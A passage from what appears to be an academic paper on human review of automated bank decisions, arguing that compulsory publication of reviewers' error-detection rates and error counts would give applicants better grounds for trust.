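Published test results would give applicants a better reason to trust a bank than knowing that it employs a reviewer. Laux's theory of institutionalised distrust requires evidence that overseers are competent, and a detection rate is such evidence. None of the vignette experiments described earlier tested whether publishing these results would make people trust the bank more.

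The indirect evidence is mixed. The British and American experiments suggest that people would respond to information about quality, but the German studies of transparency suggest that they may not distinguish an audited result from a bank's own claim. Publication could also reduce trust. An applicant who had assumed that officers catch every error might trust them less after learning that they catch 80%, although her lower trust would be more accurate.

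A detection rate alone could still mislead people, because the overseer who catches 80% of errors can also more than double the total number of errors. The bank should therefore publish the number of errors per 1,000 decisions before and after review, along with the number of cases tested and who ran the test. Publication would also have to be compulsory for every bank that uses such a system. Otherwise banks with poor results could withhold them, as some employers may have done under New York's audit law.
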